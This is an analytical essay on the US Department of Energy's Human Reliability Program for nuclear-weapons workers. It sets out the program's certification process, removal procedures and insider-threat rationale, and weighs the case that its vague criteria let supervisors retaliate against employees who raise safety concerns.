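# The Human Reliability Program and its effect on dissent, from nuclear weapons sites to AI staff

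## What the Human Reliability Program is and how a year in it runs

The Human Reliability Program (HRP) is the United States Department of Energy's system for evaluating people who work with nuclear weapons or with material that could be used to make them. Its purpose is to identify people whose judgment or reliability may be impaired by physical or mental disorders, alcohol or drugs, or any other condition that bears on safety or security. Nobody may do this work without HRP certification, which requires a new evaluation at least every twelve months. The evaluation consists of a supervisor's report, a medical examination that includes an interview with a psychologist, drug and alcohol tests, and a review of the person's security file. The program's rules are in Part 712 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

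The Department owns the plants and laboratories where this work is done, but its contractors, which are private companies and university bodies, run most of them and employ most of the staff. The contractors carry out much of the program, while federal officials make the final decisions. Defenders of the program say it is needed to guard against impaired or hostile insiders. Critics object that a supervisor can use the same powers against an employee who has raised a safety concern, and that colleagues who see this happen will keep their own concerns to themselves. Both positions depend on who may stop an employee from working, on what grounds, and who reviews the decision.

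### Who needs the certification

Section 712.10 requires certification for certain positions, so an employee enters the program by taking one of those jobs. Most of the positions involve Category I special nuclear material. Special nuclear material is plutonium, uranium-233, or uranium enriched in the isotopes 233 or 235. Category I is the top tier of the Department's protection scheme, for the amounts and forms that a thief could most readily turn into a weapon, though Part 712 doesn't state the quantities. Anyone who has access to Category I material, transports it or protects it needs certification, so the program covers guards and couriers as well as technicians. A person has access if they could divert, steal, tamper with or damage the material despite the controls around it.

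The requirement also covers people with nuclear explosive duties, which give them custody of a nuclear explosive or access to the area where one is. It also applies to people who know the weak points in the systems that protect nuclear weapons and material during transport.

The senior federal official at a site, whom the regulation calls the Manager, or the site's HRP management official may also nominate any position outside these fixed groups that could significantly affect national security or cause "unacceptable damage". That term covers a nuclear detonation, the diversion of Category I material, or a serious interruption of nuclear explosive operations. Senior officials in Washington must approve the nomination. Before making it, the nominating official must analyze the position's risks. If tighter physical or administrative controls would make the designation unnecessary, the site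 must adopt them where practicable, so evaluating the person is, on paper, the fallback for these positions.

The best available estimate of the program's size comes from paperwork that federal agencies file with the White House budget office. The Department of Energy's *Supporting Statement for the Human Reliability Program*, filed in 2022, lists 8,876 contractor employees on the yearly certification form and puts federal employees at 5 to 10 percent of all participants, which implies a total of roughly 9,300 to 9,900 people. The 2022 figures are probably not a new count. An earlier Department of Energy table, *Human Reliability Program*, lists 10,340 people on the same form in 2009 and 9,455 in the 2013 estimate. For each form in use, the 2022 figure is about 94 percent of the 2013 one, which looks like a flat deduction for federal staff from the old estimate. A Department of Energy notice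 in the Federal Register gives a much larger number, 41,321 "respondents", but it adds up four different forms, and one employee may fill in all of them.

### Two programs become one

The HRP descends from two older programs with different purposes. The Personnel Assurance Program was meant to prevent an accidental or unauthorized detonation of a weapon by an employee who had become emotionally, mentally or physically incapacitated, according to the Department of Energy's *Personnel Assurance Program* (1997). It began as an internal directive, and the Department made it a regulation in 1998. The Personnel Security Assurance Program, a regulation since 1989, was a form of access authorization for people who handled special nuclear material or could otherwise do grave damage to national security.

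By 2002 the two programs had become so similar that the Department of Energy no longer thought running both was worth the cost, and its *Human Reliability Program* (2002) proposed merging them. The Department held hearings in Albuquerque, Livermore, Amarillo and Oak Ridge, and received 212 written and 41 oral comments. It published the merged rule, *Human Reliability Program* (2004), in January 2004, and the rule took effect on April 22.

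The merger extended each program's requirements to the other's workers. Guards and material handlers now had to see a psychologist every year, as only the weapons workers had done before. The weapons workers now had to fill in a yearly security questionnaire. Everyone was subject to random alcohol tests. One commenter wanted to replace the phrase "any other condition or circumstance" with a reference to personality or behavioral tendencies. The Department refused, saying its own wording allowed a broader assessment of individuals.

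The next full revision, the Department of Energy's *Human Reliability Program* (2018), appeared in April and took effect on July 25. It dealt mostly with removals and hearings. The contractor at the Savannah River Site had complained that the standard for temporarily removing an employee was too subjective, so the Department tied every such removal to a list of behaviors and conditions in the rule. It also widened the grounds for removal by lowering the threshold for a "safety concern" from a substantial to a reasonable probability of harm. The Department added that a breach of a safety rule should lead to removal only if it casts doubt on the person's ability to do the job. Later changes have been small, apart from a step in 2026 to give Part 712 an expiry date.

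### Who does what, and for whom

Part 712 divides the work among seven kinds of official.

| Official | Part in the program | Works for |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Reviews the employee each year; can stop the employee's HRP duties at once | Usually the contractor |
| HRP management official | Weighs the results, directs temporary removals, prepares the case for revocation | The contractor or the Department |
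| Designated Physician and Designated Psychologist | Judge medical and psychological fitness | The site's medical program, with the Manager's approval |
| Site Occupational Medical Director | Heads that program and nominates the physician and the psychologist | The site's medical program |
| Personnel security specialist | Reads the employee's security file | The Department's personnel security side |
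| HRP certifying official | Grants and renews certification; reviews removals | The Department: the Manager or the Manager's designee |
| Manager | Decides whether to revoke | The Department |

In 2004 a commenter asked the Department of Energy for a less vague definition of the HRP management official, but the department declined so that each site could choose the most suitable person for the post. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, a private company called National Strategic Protective Services guarded a store of uranium-233. *Allegations of Mismanagement of the Human Reliability Program* (2017), a report by the department's Office of Inspector General, recorded that the company's general manager was the HRP management official. He decided whether his guards should hold certification and recommended them to the certifying official, a federal assistant manager. A second company assembled the files,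 picked the names for random drug tests and sent out the notices of removal.

Department of Energy officials have disagreed about whether HRP management officials should themselves undergo the evaluation. The Department's Office of Inspector General report *Management Controls over Selected Aspects of the Department of Energy's Human Reliability* (2009) found that the Pantex weapons plant in Texas certified them but the Nevada Test Site did not. The Department's chief medical officer thought the difference was important because these officials determine who gets near nuclear explosives. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons program within the Department, saw no significant risk in leaving them out. Part 712 still does not list their position among those that require certification, although a site can nominate it.

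### One employee's year

Suppose a contractor wants a technician to work in a vault that holds plutonium. Before she can start, she needs a Q access authorization, the Department's highest security clearance. She signs releases and waivers agreeing to take part in the program and allowing officials to collect and pass on her records. If she doesn't sign, her application stops. She attends a course on the program, which she will repeat every year, and takes her first drug and alcohol tests. If she has used a hallucinogen in the past five years, she is ineligible.

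Her supervisor then writes the supervisory review, which draws on personal knowledge of her and considers whether she can do HRP work reliably and safely. The supervisor reports any concern to the HRP management official. The regulation lists thirteen kinds of behavior and condition that count as a concern, from drug abuse to "any unusual conduct" that tends to show unreliability.

The medical assessment covers her history, a physical examination and laboratory tests. Her employer must first give the doctors a job task analysis, which describes what her position demands, so that they can judge her fitness for those tasks. The Designated Psychologist, or a psychologist they supervise, conducts what the regulation calls a semi-structured interview, which starts with set topics but lets the psychologist change the focus and the questions in response to her answers. She also takes a written psychological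 test when she enters the program and every third year after that, or sooner if the doctors see a reason. The psychologist may pass the results only to the Designated Physician or the Site Occupational Medical Director, and keeps the psychological record separate from her other medical records. The HRP management official receives the medical director's recommendation.

At least once every twelve months she must take a random drug test and a random alcohol test, sometimes both at once. The tests are unannounced, and she has at most two hours to appear after she gets the call. If she refuses or fails the drug test, her supervisor must take her off HRP duties immediately. If her alcohol reading is 0.02 percent or more, or she refuses that test, she is sent home for at least 24 hours. Events such as an accident or an unsafe act trigger further tests. Reasonable suspicion of drug or alcohol use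 does too, but two supervisors or managers must agree to the test, and at least one of them must be in her direct line of supervision or on the medical staff. Tests on suspicion seem to be rare. For the guard company at Oak Ridge, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General counted 503 drug tests of all kinds in 2014 and 2015, of which only three were "for cause".

If her work involves nuclear explosives, or if officials have designated her position for this rule, she may not drink alcohol in the eight hours before a shift. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General found that sites applied this rule very differently in 2009. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory required eight hours for staff with nuclear explosive duties and four for everyone else in the program. The office that moves weapons by road required ten. Five other sites had designated nobody and relied on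 the 0.02 alcohol limit alone. Rules on prescription drugs also varied. Pantex let people return to duty eight hours after taking a sedating sleep aid or a narcotic painkiller, while the medical director in Nevada recommended keeping them off HRP duties until the drug had left the body.

Meanwhile, a personnel security specialist reads her security file. Some positions also require a counterintelligence evaluation, which may include a polygraph. The Department of Energy said in 2018 that it designates these positions after a risk assessment, and that people in them undergo the evaluation at least once every five years.

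The HRP management official evaluates her using the supervisory review, the medical assessment and the test results. The certifying official then decides whether to sign the form that lets her work for up to another twelve months. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, any doubt about a person's eligibility counts against the person, "in favor of national security and/or safety".

Between certifications, a certified worker has reporting duties that extend into her private life. She must tell the medical staff immediately about any physical or mental condition that requires medication or treatment. After five consecutive days of sick leave, she must see them in person before returning to normal duties. She must report anything in her own behavior that may affect her work. She must also report any behavior or condition in another certified person that could indicate a reliability concern, even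 if she has only heard about it. She can report this to a supervisor, the HRP management official or the medical staff.

These duties work only if people know about them and are willing to comply. In 2009, an anonymous report led investigators to HRP-certified guards at Oak Ridge who were using anabolic steroids, which the standard drug test did not cover. Some of the guards said they had not known they had to report such drugs, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General.

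### How the certification differs from a clearance

HRP certification and a security clearance are separate decisions made under separate regulations. A clearance, which the Department grants or denies under 10 CFR Part 710, permits access to classified information or special nuclear material. HRP certification permits a person to perform particular duties. Certification requires a clearance, which for the technician is a Q access authorization, but many people with clearances are not HRP certified.

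HRP certification and security clearances also rest on different evidence. The Department of Energy's *Human Reliability Program* (2017), the proposal that led to the 2018 revision, pointed out that officials who decide on clearances may not consider what the person's job requires. HRP officials must consider those requirements. A tremor or a course of sedatives may be irrelevant to whether someone can keep a secret but decisive for someone who assembles explosives.

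Because the clearance and HRP decisions are separate, HRP officials may withhold the technician's certification over a worry about her finances even if clearance officials have already looked into it and resolved it in her favor. But if the Department of Energy suspends her clearance, the HRP management official must temporarily remove her from HRP duties, and her HRP case waits for the outcome. If she then loses the clearance, her HRP certification ends automatically. The Department classes this as an "administrative termination", the same category as retirement or a move to another job, and it carries no right to an HRP hearing. She has to make her defense in the clearance proceedings, which have their own hearing.

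### From removal to the Manager's decision

The HRP management official can start a removal if the yearly evaluation turns up a concern, and the medical staff can recommend one for a health condition. The supervisor is the official closest to the employee and can act the fastest. A supervisor who has a "reasonable belief" that the technician is not reliable must remove her from HRP duties immediately, and needs nobody's consent first. The belief must be based on a safety or security concern and involve at least one of the thirteen listed behaviors and conditions.

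She stops her HRP duties immediately. Her supervisor must bar her from the areas that hold Category I material, even with an escort, and notify the HRP management official within 24 hours. The management official then directs a temporary removal, which is her formal status while the concern is examined. Part 712 treats the removal as a precaution, not a finding that she is unfit, and it is not in itself a reason for her to lose pay or benefits.

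The HRP management official must notify an employee in writing within five business days of placing her on temporary removal. The Department of Energy explained that the five days allow for cases such as an employee who is away sick, that notice should otherwise go out immediately, and that an email is enough. This requirement was new in 2018. Under the old text, a supervisor who ordered an immediate removal had to give the employee written notice with the reason within 24 hours, but nobody had to write to an employee whose removal began with the management official. Guards at Oak Ridge complained about this. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General found in 2017 that the company had broken no rule, but warned that an employee without a written rationale may be unable to question the removal. Under the current text, the management official must notify every removed employee in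 writing of the removal, but nobody is obliged any longer to give her the reason at this stage.

The Oak Ridge inspectors also found that two employees kept performing HRP duties for up to six days after the certifying official had decided to remove them, because the signed letters were slow to reach the company that passed on the access restrictions.

With the technician off her duties, the HRP management official evaluates what happened. Section 712.19 sets no deadline for this. If the official concludes that she still meets the requirements, the official directs the supervisor to reinstate her, explains why in writing, and informs her and the certifying official. In that event the whole episode may have begun and ended among employees of the contractor, with a federal official hearing of the result. (If the concern is one of security, the management official has to notify the certifying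 official and the Department's personnel security office earlier on.)

If the management official concludes that she does not meet the requirements, that official prepares a case chronology from the HRP file. Part 712 defines the chronology as a written recitation of all the actions that support a recommendation to revoke. The supervisor does not write it, although the file may well begin with the supervisor's notice. The chronology goes to the certifying official. In an ordinary case at a contractor-run site, this is the first time a federal official makes a decision about her removal. The certifying official can send her back to work, keep her on temporary removal until she completes a specified step such as a medical assessment or treatment, or recommend revocation to the Manager.

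The Manager can likewise reinstate the technician, continue the removal pending specified steps, or revoke her certification. Section 712.19 gives her no formal opportunity to respond to the chronology before the Manager decides. A Manager who decides to revoke must have the HRP management official write an evaluative report setting out the grounds, which a government lawyer checks for legal sufficiency. The 2017 proposal would have required the report before the Manager's decision. The Department of Energy moved it to after the decision in the final rule, reasoning that a document stating the basis for a revocation should be written when the Manager determines that revocation is right.

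The Manager then sends the technician a letter with the reasons and the report, minus any parts the Department may withhold under privacy or freedom-of-information law. She has 20 working days from the day she receives it to ask the Manager to reconsider or to request a hearing.

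## The case for evaluating people continuously

A supervisor's power to stop an employee's work on a "reasonable belief" is unusual. The Department of Energy justifies it by the harm that one person in an HRP position could do. In 2004 it said that alcohol misuse by such a person could lead to an accidental or unauthorized nuclear detonation, the misuse of deadly force by a guard, a criticality incident (an uncontrolled chain reaction), or the misuse of classified information. Most employers can wait for an unreliable employee to make a mistake and then correct it, but a nuclear detonation can't be undone, so the Department tries to identify unreliable people beforehand.

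The record of nuclear theft suggests that employees are the right people to watch. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) concluded that insiders carried out or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In 1992, for example, Leonid Smirnov stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a plant in Podolsk, Russia. Insiders have also sabotaged plants, as in 1982, when one detonated explosives on the reactor vessel of South Africa's Koeberg plant before it began operating. He apparently meant to send a message, not to spread radioactivity, but someone with worse intentions could use the same access.

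Smirnov had been a trusted employee for many years, so defenders want evaluation to continue after hiring. A clearance investigation covers a person's life only up to the day it closes. If an employee starts drinking heavily a month later, the Department may not find out until the next investigation, possibly years later. The HRP shortens that delay to twelve months at most, and to days if the employee or a colleague reports the change.

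### Warning signs that nobody acted on

Between 2002 and 2008 Sharif Mobley carried supplies and did maintenance at five American nuclear power plants. He had unescorted access, though not to the plants' vital areas. Bunn and Sagan recount that he called non-Muslim coworkers "infidels" and told fellow union members to "look out" if a holy war came. The plants' rules required workers to report suspicious behavior, but apparently none of his union colleagues did. In March 2010 Yemeni authorities arrested him over alleged involvement in al-Qaeda and the shooting of a guard during an escape attempt. Security Magazine's *Al Qaeda Suspect at U.S. Nuclear Plants* reports that the inspector general of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civil nuclear plants, investigated and found that he did not have access to the plants' computer systems or to sensitive security information.

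Mobley's plants were outside the HRP. If the program had covered them, he would have had a yearly interview with a psychologist and a yearly review by his supervisor, and either might have revealed his views. But the people who heard him express those views were his coworkers, and they already had a duty to report. A second program with the same duty would have helped only if they had been more willing to report under it. The civil industry's regulators have since worked on that weakness. *Audit of NRC's Oversight of the Access Authorization Program*, by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) Office of the Inspector General, recommended that training in behavioral observation cover signs of possible terrorist intent. *Access Authorization* (2025), an NRC inspection procedure, has inspectors check whether each plant carries out its behavioral observation measures.

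In November 2009 Major Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, shot and killed thirteen people at Fort Hood, Texas. He had defended suicide bombing and Osama bin Laden in front of peers and supervisors for years, yet all his formal evaluations were positive. Drawing on work by the political scientist Amy Zegart, Bunn and Sagan give several reasons why nobody, including his superiors, removed him. The removal process was slow and cumbersome. Some officers feared that disciplining a Muslim for his political statements would look like discrimination. Hasan's superiors at Walter Reed, the Army hospital where he worked, also knew that he would soon move to Fort Hood and no longer be their responsibility.

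The HRP would have removed the first of those obstacles, since under it a supervisor can remove someone immediately, but it would have done less about the others. A supervisor who writes a dishonestly kind evaluation for the Army can do the same in a supervisory review. Part 712 also does little to stop one site from passing a troublesome employee to another. The current Department of Energy text requires the new site to verify that the employee holds a current certification, enroll them in its testing program, keep to the twelve-month schedule and give site-specific instruction. These steps do not include reading the previous supervisor's reviews.

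Some insiders would probably pass any evaluation. Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed lie detector tests. In Northern Ireland in 2004, robbers allegedly kidnapped the families of two bank managers and forced the managers to help steal £26 million. Evaluation cannot identify people who will be coerced, because they are reliable until someone threatens them. Bunn and Sagan therefore recommend screening and monitoring but warn managers not to assume that either is completely effective.

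### How the Department answered its commenters

Commenters on the 2002 proposal raised many of the objections that critics still make. On privacy, the Department of Energy replied that people in these positions have a reduced expectation of privacy, and that its interest in their reliability outweighs the privacy they can still expect. One commenter wanted alcohol tests only where there was reasonable suspicion. The Department refused because it considered HRP work at least as sensitive as work in transportation or civil nuclear power, which already had random testing, and thought its rules should be at least as strict. Civil practice may now be loosening, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposes a lower random testing rate for most plant employees. The Department would not have to follow, because it aimed to be at least as strict, but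 the comparison would become a weaker defense of testing every member every year.

The Department had better evidence for the alcohol limit than for the psychological evaluation. Several commenters wanted to raise the limit from 0.02 to at least 0.04 percent. The Department cited a review by the Department of Transportation that found clear impairment above 0.04 and some impairment at 0.02, the lowest level that instruments can reliably measure. It said the purpose of the psychological evaluation is to find behavior or conditions that raise a security concern or affect safe work, but it cited no research on how well the evaluation does this, though it requires the written test to be "scientifically validated". When a commenter suggested giving that test every five years instead of every three, the Department replied only that the older weapons program had used three.

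Another commenter called the medical assessment a "fishing expedition". The Department answered that the job task analysis limits the assessment to conditions that matter to the person's actual duties, and that doctors ignore those that are clinically insignificant. Other commenters asked for a list of disqualifying conditions, but the Department refused, saying that disqualification depends on the job and on the physician's judgment. The two replies are consistent, but they leave an employee relying on the doctor's judgment, because no written list limits what may count against her. The Department also declined to specify the security concerns that supervisors should look for in their review, saying that training would cover these.

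The Department made some concessions on fairness. It kept the rule that two supervisors or managers must agree before an employee is tested on suspicion, because the second person protects the employee. Transportation employers need only one. The Department also let members refer themselves for a medical assessment, but it refused to let an employee obtain a second, confirming blood test for alcohol.

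By the 2018 revision, few people were still commenting. The Department of Energy heard from three individuals and one contractor, and it set aside 13 of the contractor's 20 comments as outside the scope of the proposal. One of its answers showed that only people who have lost their certification can ask for reconsideration or a hearing, which excludes applicants because they have no certification to revoke.

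### The protections that defenders cite

Defenders can point out that the psychologist's results go only to the site's physicians, so a supervisor has no right to read them. But if the medical staff recommend removal or work restrictions, they must write to the HRP management official. That official is often a contractor's employee, so the employer still learns of the recommendation.

The job task analysis is a firmer protection in one respect, because the current Department of Energy text requires one before any evaluation can go ahead. But its value depends on how honestly the employer describes the work.

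A member who completes an approved drug or alcohol rehabilitation program can also regain certification, subject to the medical director's evaluation and three years of unannounced follow-up tests and counseling. Defenders value this because people who expect treatment and a return to work have more reason to admit a problem than people who expect dismissal. The rule that a removal is not in itself cause for loss of pay serves the same purpose, if employers honor it.

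Finally, only the federal Manager can revoke a certification, and the Manager must give written reasons. This is the strongest protection for someone whose case gets that far, but it does less for someone who spends weeks on temporary removal and then returns without a decision from any federal official. Part 712 also lets contractors set stricter employment standards for the people they nominate, so a contractor can exclude someone the Department would have accepted.

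### Whether the duty to report brings out safety concerns

Some defenders also argue that the program encourages people to speak up, since members must report one another's unreliable behavior. These reports can reveal real problems, as the anonymous report about steroid use at Oak Ridge did. The duty also leaves members some discretion. When a commenter objected to reporting a colleague seen buying a drink, the Department of Energy replied that ordinary drinking is not reportable and that the observer must judge whether a colleague's drinking is chronic and excessive.

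But the duty concerns the conduct and condition of other certified people. Suppose the technician sees a colleague skip a step in a procedure for handling plutonium. She must report it if it suggests that he is unreliable, because violations of safety procedures are on the regulation's list of concerns. Now suppose a manager shortens the procedure to meet a deadline, and everyone follows the new version correctly. If the manager is not certified, as some are not, the duty does not cover his conduct. Even if he is certified, his decision may be a bad one without suggesting that he is impaired or untrustworthy. She may have other legal grounds and channels for objecting, but the HRP has not required her to object. It has also given her practice in reporting her peers to the same managers whose decisions she would have to challenge.

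A report is useful only if someone handles it properly. The NRC received allegations that guards were sleeping on duty at Peach Bottom, one of the plants where Mobley had worked. Its inspector general later called the regional office's handling of them "inconsistent", according to *NRC Inspector General Releases Investigative Report* by POGO, a campaign group whose letter had prompted the investigation. POGO blamed the NRC's practice of letting a plant's operator investigate its own management failures. HRP reports also go first to people at the site.

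Bunn and Sagan argue that disgruntled employees are more likely to become insider threats and less likely to report suspicious behavior. They recommend complaint and ombudsman processes whose results employees can see. If they are right, a site that discourages complaints about management weakens its defense against insiders.

### Rare dangers and false alarms

Defenders of continuous evaluation need evidence that it identifies dangerous people without flagging too many harmless ones. The best-known figures come from a study by Andrew Moore, Dawn Cappelli and Randall Trzeciak of insiders who sabotaged computer systems in critical infrastructure. Bunn and Sagan report that supervisors or coworkers had been worried about 97 percent of the insiders beforehand, and that 92 percent of the attacks followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal, a demotion or a dispute with the employer.

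These figures support the claim that attackers usually give warning. A supervisor can't use them to estimate how likely a worrying employee is to attack, because the researchers started with people who had already attacked. Many harmless employees also quarrel with their employers. After a Saudi air force officer killed three American sailors at Pensacola Naval Air Station in December 2019, ClearanceJobs' *Rethinking Red Flags* (2019), an article in the trade press, listed the behavior people could have noticed. The list began with a complaint he lodged against an instructor who had mocked his mustache. Very few people who make such a complaint go on to kill anybody, even though this one is easy to see as a warning in hindsight.

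Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 10,000 certified people intend theft or sabotage, and that the evaluation flags 90 percent of those 10 and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. It would flag 9 dangerous people and about 500 harmless ones, so a flagged person would have about a 2 percent chance of being dangerous. The chance is much higher for a more common condition, such as a serious alcohol problem. If 500 of the 10,000 had one, the same error rates would flag 450 of them and 475 other people, so about 49 percent of those flagged would have the problem.

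| Condition (all figures assumed) | People who have it | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to steal or sabotage | 10 | 9 | 500 | 2% |
| Serious alcohol problem | 500 | 450 | 475 | 49% |

The evaluation is equally accurate in both rows, and only the number of people with the condition differs. This suggests that the case for the HRP is much stronger for impairment than for hostile intent. Impairment is fairly common and a breath test or medical examination can confirm it, while hostile intent is rare and has no comparable test. A second review would help. If it cleared nine in ten of the false flags for hostile intent and missed none of the real ones, about 50 harmless people would still be flagged alongside the 9 dangerous ones. But the HRP management official often starts from the supervisor's notice, so the supervisor's mistake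 may survive the review.

Defenders have a good reply, which is that removing 500 people to stop 9 may be a reasonable trade because a missed saboteur could destroy a city, while a falsely flagged employee spends a period away from sensitive work. The same reasoning supports resolving any doubt against the employee. But it depends on a false flag doing the employee little harm. If removal means losing pay, overtime or reputation, the trade gets worse, and colleagues may stop reporting one another to avoid causing that harm.

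Too many false alarms can also wear out the people who respond to them. In 2012 three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, got through four fences at the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee and reached the wall of a building that holds weapons-grade uranium. Bunn and Sagan report that a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had apparently grown tired of checking them. Supervisors may react the same way if they see one concern after another come to nothing.

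The Department of Energy has never claimed that the program catches everyone. When a commenter observed in 2002 that a site could perform every required task and still miss a risk, the Department agreed that the process "still could fail". Asked how it would measure effectiveness, it promised site evaluations and continuous monitoring of the program's elements. These can show whether a site holds its interviews and tests on time, but not how many dangerous people the program finds or how many harmless people it removes. The Department may soon have to justify the program again, because *Zero-Based Regulating*, a direct final rule it published in May 2026, provides for Part 712 to expire on a set date unless the Department extends it.

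## The case that the rule leaves room for reprisal

A harmless employee can lose her HRP duties because a supervisor made an honest mistake or wanted to punish her for complaining. Critics worry about such punishment. POGO's *GAO Report Confirms DOE has Failed to Protect Whistleblowers* argues that the Department's contractors have created a culture of fear that threatens to suppress safety concerns. The article draws on a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, and quotes a contractor employee: "They will make an example of anyone who challenges them." As a possible motive, it cites Senator Claire McCaskill's statement that contractors want everything to go smoothly so that they collect the extra payments in their contracts.

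POGO's article does not mention the HRP. A manager can also punish an employee by demoting her or writing a bad appraisal, so critics of the HRP need to show that it gives managers more power to retaliate. That part of their case depends on the text of Part 712, especially what a supervisor may count against an employee and who has to check it.

### The thirteen kinds of behavior

Section 712.13(c) of the current Department of Energy rule lists thirteen kinds of behavior and conditions that indicate a concern. Someone other than the supervisor can check seven of them against a medical examination, a test, a record or a witness. The other six depend partly or mostly on the supervisor's impression of the employee's conduct. The table shows both groups.

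| How someone else could check it | Behavior or condition |
|---|---|
| Medical examination or laboratory test | Disorders that impair the person's work; suicidal tendencies or attempts; use of illegal drugs or abuse of legal ones; alcohol use disorders |
| Records or witnesses | Arrest, conviction or conduct that warrants a criminal referral; attempts or threats to destroy property or life; recurring financial irresponsibility |
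| Partly records, partly the supervisor's impression | Signs of deceit or delinquency; irresponsibility in assigned duties; a mixed entry that covers failure to comply with work directives, hostility toward coworkers or authority, uncontrolled anger, safety and security violations, and repeated absence |
| Mostly the supervisor's impression | Inability to deal with stress, or appearing to be under unusual stress; marked changes in behavior, moodiness, depression or other loss of emotional control; "any unusual conduct" or circumstance that tends to show unreliability |

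Suppose the technician reports that a radiation alarm in her vault keeps failing, and her supervisor tells her to drop the matter. If she raises it twice more in front of colleagues, the supervisor could record hostility toward authority. If she refuses to enter the vault until someone repairs the alarm, she has failed to comply with a work directive. If she loses sleep and looks exhausted, she appears to be under unusual stress, and the rule requires only the appearance. If she starts keeping a private log of the failures, the supervisor could call that unusual conduct. In each entry, the supervisor could describe something the technician really did and leave out the alarm.

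The mixed entry can also put an employee in the wrong whatever she does. If her supervisor orders her to skip a required safety check, she violates a safety procedure by obeying and defies a work directive by refusing. When the facts are clear, a sensible official probably wouldn't fault her for refusing an unsafe order. But she and her supervisor, who writes the review, may disagree about whether the check was required.

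In 2018, the Department of Energy tied every removal to this list to answer the complaint that the standard was too subjective. But the same revision added "any unusual conduct" to the list, and the department gave no example of such conduct when it proposed the addition in 2017. A supervisor who can't fit an employee's behavior under the other twelve entries can try that one, so the list restricts supervisors less than it seems to.

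Defenders can point to definitions that narrow the list. Part 712 defines reliability as the ability to adhere to security and safety rules, so unusual conduct should count only if it casts doubt on that ability. Reporting a broken alarm suggests that an employee has it. A supervisor also needs a safety or security concern before removing anyone. A safety concern requires a reasonable probability of harm, which an angry email doesn't normally create.

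The definition of a security concern is looser, requiring only information that "raises a question" about whether certifying the person would endanger national security. A supervisor with a grudge might prefer to cite a security concern, but the HRP management official must then notify federal officials early.

Defenders of a broad list also make the good general argument that nobody can write down every warning sign in advance. In 2004 a commenter wanted to add domestic violence and workplace incidents that lead to discipline. The Department of Energy replied that the existing entries covered both, and that it did not intend the list to be exhaustive. Sharif Mobley and Nidal Hasan should have worried the people around them mainly because of what they said. A list confined to diagnoses, arrests and test results would probably have missed both men. This is a reason to keep the vague entries,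 but it doesn't justify leaving a supervisor free to apply them to an employee who has just complained about that supervisor.

### When the supervisor is the subject of the complaint

Employees' safety concerns are often about their own supervisors' decisions. The Department of Energy's rule, Part 712, doesn't require a supervisor whose decision an employee has complained about to hand that employee's yearly review to someone else, or even to mention the complaint in it. The rule does require the Designated Physician and the Designated Psychologist to report certain facts about themselves, such as a criminal charge or treatment for alcohol abuse, but not conflicts of interest. Supervisors have no similar duty.

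Defenders reply that the supervisor sees the employee at work and is most likely to notice a change. A reviewer who didn't know the employee could avoid the conflict of interest but would have little to put in the review. Other people also conduct the other three parts of the yearly evaluation, so a hostile review need not decide the outcome. This is a reasonable defense of the yearly review, but immediate removal is different because the supervisor acts alone.

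Removal also comes before any inquiry. Under section 712.19, the HRP management official "shall" direct a temporary removal on receiving the supervisor's written notice. An official who suspects the supervisor of acting on a grudge can investigate and then reinstate the employee, but cannot refuse the initial removal.

Part 712 sets a stricter standard for testing an employee on suspicion than for removing one immediately. The test requires a second official's agreement and an articulable belief based on particular facts, but the removal requires only one supervisor's "reasonable belief", which the rule does not define. An employee would seem to need the protection of a second official more when facing a removal of indefinite length than when facing a breath test.

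Defenders reply that a supervisor who sees an unstable person next to a nuclear explosive should not have to look for a colleague before acting. That urgency justifies letting the supervisor act alone in the first hour, but it doesn't explain why nobody is required to check later in the process whether the employee had recently complained about the supervisor.

Removal may also harm the employee more than it used to. Part 712 used to require a personnel action, such as temporary reassignment to other work, when a supervisor removed someone. The Department of Energy proposed deleting that requirement in 2017, and supervisors now only have to ask the personnel office what should happen next. An employer can still find the employee other work.

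Managers can also refer a certified employee for a medical evaluation and ask the Designated Psychologist to assess her fitness. Section 712.14 sets no threshold for such a referral, so a manager could use one to suggest that someone who keeps complaining is unwell. Defenders can fairly say that the psychologist is a check on this, because psychologists answer to the site's medical director and not to the employee's supervisor. If the technician explained about the alarm in the interview, an honest psychologist might conclude that she is healthy and has good reason to be upset.

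### Doubt, old concerns and the duty to cooperate

Section 712.11(f) requires officials to resolve any doubt about an employee's eligibility against the employee. The Department of Energy proposed this rule in 2017 to emphasize that national security and safety are the program's top concerns, and modeled it on the department's own clearance regulation. If an employee loses her certification and asks for a hearing, the judge must apply the same rule.

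The rule is especially hard on an employee in a reprisal case, where the main evidence may be her word against the supervisor's. Suppose an official thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the supervisor exaggerated the employee's hostility and that she is reliable. She would win if the official had to decide which account was more likely. But the remaining 30 percent is a doubt about her eligibility, and the official must resolve it against her even though the supervisor hasn't proved the accusation.

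Defenders would say the rule should work this way. If there really were a 30 percent chance that someone was unfit to handle plutonium, few people would want her to carry on. They could add that losing a certification is not a punishment, and that the Department treats clearance holders the same way. However, the rule doesn't distinguish between a doubt that comes from the employee's conduct and one that comes from an accuser with a motive. An official who considered the supervisor's motive might put the chance that she is unfit much lower than 30 percent, but Part 712 doesn't require anyone to consider it.

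Section 712.16(c) lets HRP officials reconsider security concerns that clearance officials have already resolved in the employee's favor. Under the 2004 rule, an employee removed over a security concern could use the clearance procedures to resolve it, which included a written statement of the issues and a chance to respond. The Department of Energy argued in 2017 that these procedures were inadequate for HRP purposes, and that HRP staff had the expertise to make "predictive judgments" about safety and security risks.

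The argument makes sense when the employee's job changes the meaning of a fact, but the section does not require new facts or new duties. Even if the technician had already explained an old debt to the clearance officials' satisfaction, an HRP official could raise it again a week after she complained about the alarm. A careful certifying official might notice the suspicious timing, but no provision requires anyone to ask why the debt has come up again.

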